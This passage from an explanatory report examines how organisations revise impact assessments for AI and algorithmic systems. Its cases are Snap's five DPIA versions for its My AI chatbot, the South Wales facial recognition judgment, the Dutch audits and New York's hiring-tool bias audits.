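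The sample is small and FRA doesn't present it as representative. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so many respondents were still waiting for guidance. FRA also had trouble finding people willing to talk, perhaps because of legal uncertainty and a lack of trust. The findings rest on what people said about their assessments, and they may have described them more favourably than the documents would justify.

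### Five versions of Snap's assessment

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published an unusually detailed account of how one data protection impact assessment (DPIA) changed. Its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) concerns My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI technology that Snap added to its messaging app, Snapchat. Snap wrote five versions of the DPIA in nine months.

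| Version | Date | Events around that date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers three days later |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Snap opened it to all UK users six days later |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded every version on the same day |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap sent this version to the ICO on the same day |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | The ICO had issued provisional findings against Snap on 6 October |

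When the ICO first asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined to share it, describing it as a "live document" that it was still updating. Snap's four versions in three months fit that description, but their content was less impressive.

In each of the first four versions, Snap rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high and marked it as accepted. A high remaining risk would have required Snap to consult the ICO before launch, which it hadn't done. Snap said that its staff had judged the risk to be medium, but that someone had recorded the wrong rating in the first version and the team had repeated it three times without noticing. The ICO accepted this explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed witness statement, but remarked on how often such an important error had gone uncorrected.

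The mistake was easy to miss because the early versions gave ratings such as "probable" and "significant" without reasons. If Snap had explained why it considered the risk to teenagers medium, the word "high" beside that explanation would have looked odd to the next reader.

The early versions also handled a mitigation poorly. The first three relied on a notice telling new users not to share confidential or sensitive information with the chatbot. Snap then moved this instruction to a support page, where fewer people would presumably see it, despite evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. The fourth version mentioned the support page but didn't explain the move.

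In October 2023 the ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA. The findings were provisional, and the main concern was children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023).

The fifth version of Snap's impact assessment for My AI was much more thorough. In it, Snap described step by step which data went to OpenAI and which went to Microsoft, the supplier of the advertisements. Snap also gave reasons for each risk rating, assessed the risks to teenagers separately, and explained why it had rejected other mitigations. It revised the notice in December 2023, and by February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account.

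In May 2024 the ICO concluded that the fifth version of Snap's DPIA for My AI complied with the law, and it closed the case without an enforcement notice. My AI had been in use for almost nine months by the time Snap completed that version. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing products to market.

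The ICO made no final finding that the first four versions broke the law, and it didn't examine whether My AI otherwise complied with data protection rules. It also declined to endorse some of Snap's conclusions, such as its claim that people are, if anything, more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that a regulator can get a company to improve its assessment, but weaker evidence that the chatbot became safer.

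### Facial recognition in South Wales

In an older case, nobody revised the assessment of a camera system that South Wales Police used to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. A member of the public challenged its use, and in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) the Court of Appeal found fault with both the force's DPIA and its approach to discrimination.

The court rejected the complaint that the DPIA had ignored privacy, because the document discussed the right to private life and made clear that the cameras would scan large numbers of people. But the DPIA assumed that the force would respect that right. The court disagreed, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The DPIA had therefore failed to assess the risks from this freedom or to set out measures against them. An assessment can describe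 a system accurately and still fail because its legal conclusion is wrong, so a reviewer should check the law as well as the facts.

The lower court had proposed that an assessment in such cases fails if the organisation's approach was "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking", a test the ICO later quoted in its Snap decision. The test allows reasonable disagreement about a rating, but not an assessment that starts from a false premise.

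British public bodies must also consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police wrote an equality assessment titled "Initial Assessment" in April 2017 and had not written another by the time of the judgment more than three years later. The court held that the duty continues for as long as the policy does. It also held that trialling a policy is no excuse for postponing the duty and is, if anything, when an authority most needs to gather the information.

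The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that the force could not tell from this check whether the software was biased.

A police officer had also analysed 290 alerts from the system and seen no sign of bias:

| | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
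| Men | 188 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 84 | 82% |

The court found that these were the wrong statistics, because they left out everyone who had walked past without causing an alert. Without a count of those people, the same 290 alerts could mean that the software wrongly flagged men at a higher rate than women, or the reverse. In a hypothetical crowd of 50,000 men and 50,000 women, it would have wrongly flagged about 25 in every 10,000 men and 17 in every 10,000 women, so men would have been worse off. In a crowd of 80,000 men and 20,000 women, the rates would have been about 16 in every 10,000 men and 42 in every 10,000 women, so women would have been much worse off.

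The force couldn't supply the missing numbers because it almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match the watchlist. This protected their privacy but made it impossible to check for bias with live data. A force could instead test the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it knows.

Finally, the force relied on the software's manufacturer. One of the manufacturer's managers said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The force obtained this statement only after the legal challenge began. The court found the secrecy understandable, but held that the force couldn't delegate its own duty. The force had never checked the software for unacceptable bias, either directly or through an independent expert. The court concluded that the force had not done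 enough to find out whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was.

### What has happened since

In August 2025 the ICO reported on an audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police. According to Nation.Cymru, the auditors found a "high level of assurance" that the forces had working data protection procedures. *South Wales Police and Gwent Police* (2025) still tells South Wales Police to review its policies at appropriate intervals, show full version control and notify staff of changes. Computer Weekly notes that the ICO gave no detail on how the forces judge whether their use of facial recognition is necessary and proportionate. The forces have published a 75-page *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment* for facial recognition, so outsiders can compare later versions with it.

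After reviewing its earlier documents, London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy in September 2024 that limits live facial recognition to three kinds of use and sets criteria for watchlists and locations. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court upheld this policy and found it materially different from the one in South Wales. Police had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, in February 2024, before the new policy, because the software matched him with a picture of his brother.

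The ruling supports clear limits on officers' discretion, but it doesn't settle whether the force has tested its software for bias well enough, because the claimants didn't argue that the force had neglected its equality duty or that the policy was disproportionate. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported plans for an appeal.

### Audits in the Netherlands and New York

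Public auditors have covered more systems, though in less depth. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, and only three met all of its basic requirements. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems at 70 government bodies and found that more than half of the systems had no risk assessment. The 2024 count was only an inventory, so it doesn't show whether anyone had fixed the six algorithms that failed in 2022. Lack of expertise may be part of the problem. FRA cites a pilot of the Dutch impact assessment for algorithms in which some government organisations didn't have the right skills.

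New York City comes closest to a real test of compulsory yearly reviews. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that lets employers use certain hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so when an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

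The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Fixed review dates evidently achieve little if nobody checks whether the reviews take place. The law also doesn't require employers to change anything when an audit finds a large difference between groups.

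### How failed reviews look from outside

The same few failures recur in these cases, and an outsider can often recognise them from the documents.

| Failure | Typical signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | No entries for years, or results that led to no decision | The employment deployer that measured bias and changed nothing |
| New date, same content | Identical ratings and wording in successive versions | Snap's rating of the risk to teenagers |
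| Scope too narrow | The same few rights each time, or statistics that leave out some of the people affected | The police analysis of alerts |
| Borrowed assurance | Claims about the vendor's data or tests that the deployer can't check | The manufacturer's statement in South Wales |
| Review only after a complaint | Evidence that dates from after a lawsuit or a regulator's letter | Snap's fifth version |

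The signs don't always reveal the cause. South Wales Police may have left its equality assessment alone because nobody was responsible for it, or because the person responsible saw no reason to reopen it. The judgment records only that the force saw no concerns in the first assessment that needed further investigation. Before recommending a new owner, a reviewer should therefore ask who was supposed to look at the document and what they did.

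Comparing two versions side by side is a quick way to find text that nobody has reconsidered, but unchanged text can still be correct. A better check is to ask someone to explain the rating of the most serious risk without looking at the document. At Snap, a colleague who had attended the risk meetings would presumably have answered "medium", exposing the error in a few minutes.

A vendor's statement can also be useful evidence if it includes figures for the relevant groups and the deployer can verify some of them, but it becomes a problem when it replaces the deployer's own enquiries. A complaint is a good reason to start a review, but it is a failure if complaints are the deployer's only way to notice that something is wrong.

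### Whether assessments are mostly paperwork

A sceptic could use much of this evidence to argue that impact assessments are mostly paperwork. My AI stayed available throughout the inquiry, which ended once Snap had produced a better assessment. A New York employer can comply with the law by publishing its audit results, even if they are bad. The Court of Appeal described the British equality duty as one of process and not outcome, so an authority can meet it and still make a poor decision.

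The court answered that good processes tend to lead to better-informed decisions, and that they make authorities accountable whatever the outcome. This is plausible, but it is a general argument without measurements to support it. The sceptic would reasonably want an example of a system that changed because of a review.

Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot after live results contradicted its earlier tests, and Rotterdam's human rights assessment advised against using a fraud detection system. In a smaller case, an education deployer asked for a fairer reading test because someone had considered which children the test might misjudge. Snap introduced new controls for parents, but the ICO's decision doesn't establish whether the inquiry caused them.

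The difference seems to be what happens to the findings. In Amsterdam they went to an official who could stop the project, and Snap faced a regulator that could order it to stop processing data. The employment deployer also had findings, but apparently nobody had to act on them. So "paperwork" fairly describes an assessment that is merely filed, but not every assessment. FRA similarly argues that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent oversight with enough money and expertise.

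These examples may not be typical. Courts and regulators mostly see cases where someone has objected, and a company that drops a bad tool after a good review has little reason to announce it. The published record could therefore make reviews look worse than they are. It could also make them look better, because many poor assessments never reach a court or regulator.

### How little anyone measures about updates

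None of this evidence shows how often organisations revise an assessment after a material change. The Dutch inventory recorded whether a risk assessment existed, and the New York study recorded whether an employer had published an audit. FRA conducted too few interviews to estimate a rate. Canada requires federal departments to publish their assessments, so a researcher could compare the dates of successive versions with the dates of changes to the systems, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

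Counting new versions wouldn't be enough to judge how well an assessment is maintained. Snap's would rank near the top by that count, with four versions in three months, but its most important rating was wrong in all four.

Checking whether assessments were reviewed after material changes would be more informative than counting how many have a recent date. Suppose an auditor examines 200 systems and finds that 150 of their assessments, or 75 per cent, are dated within the past year. Suppose also that 60 of the 200 systems changed materially during that year, and that someone revised the conclusions or recorded a reason for keeping them in only 12 of those cases. The review rate after a material change is then 20 per cent. The auditor can't calculate this rate from the assessments alone, because the change won't appear in a neglected assessment. Release notes, staffing records and complaints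 are better places to look.
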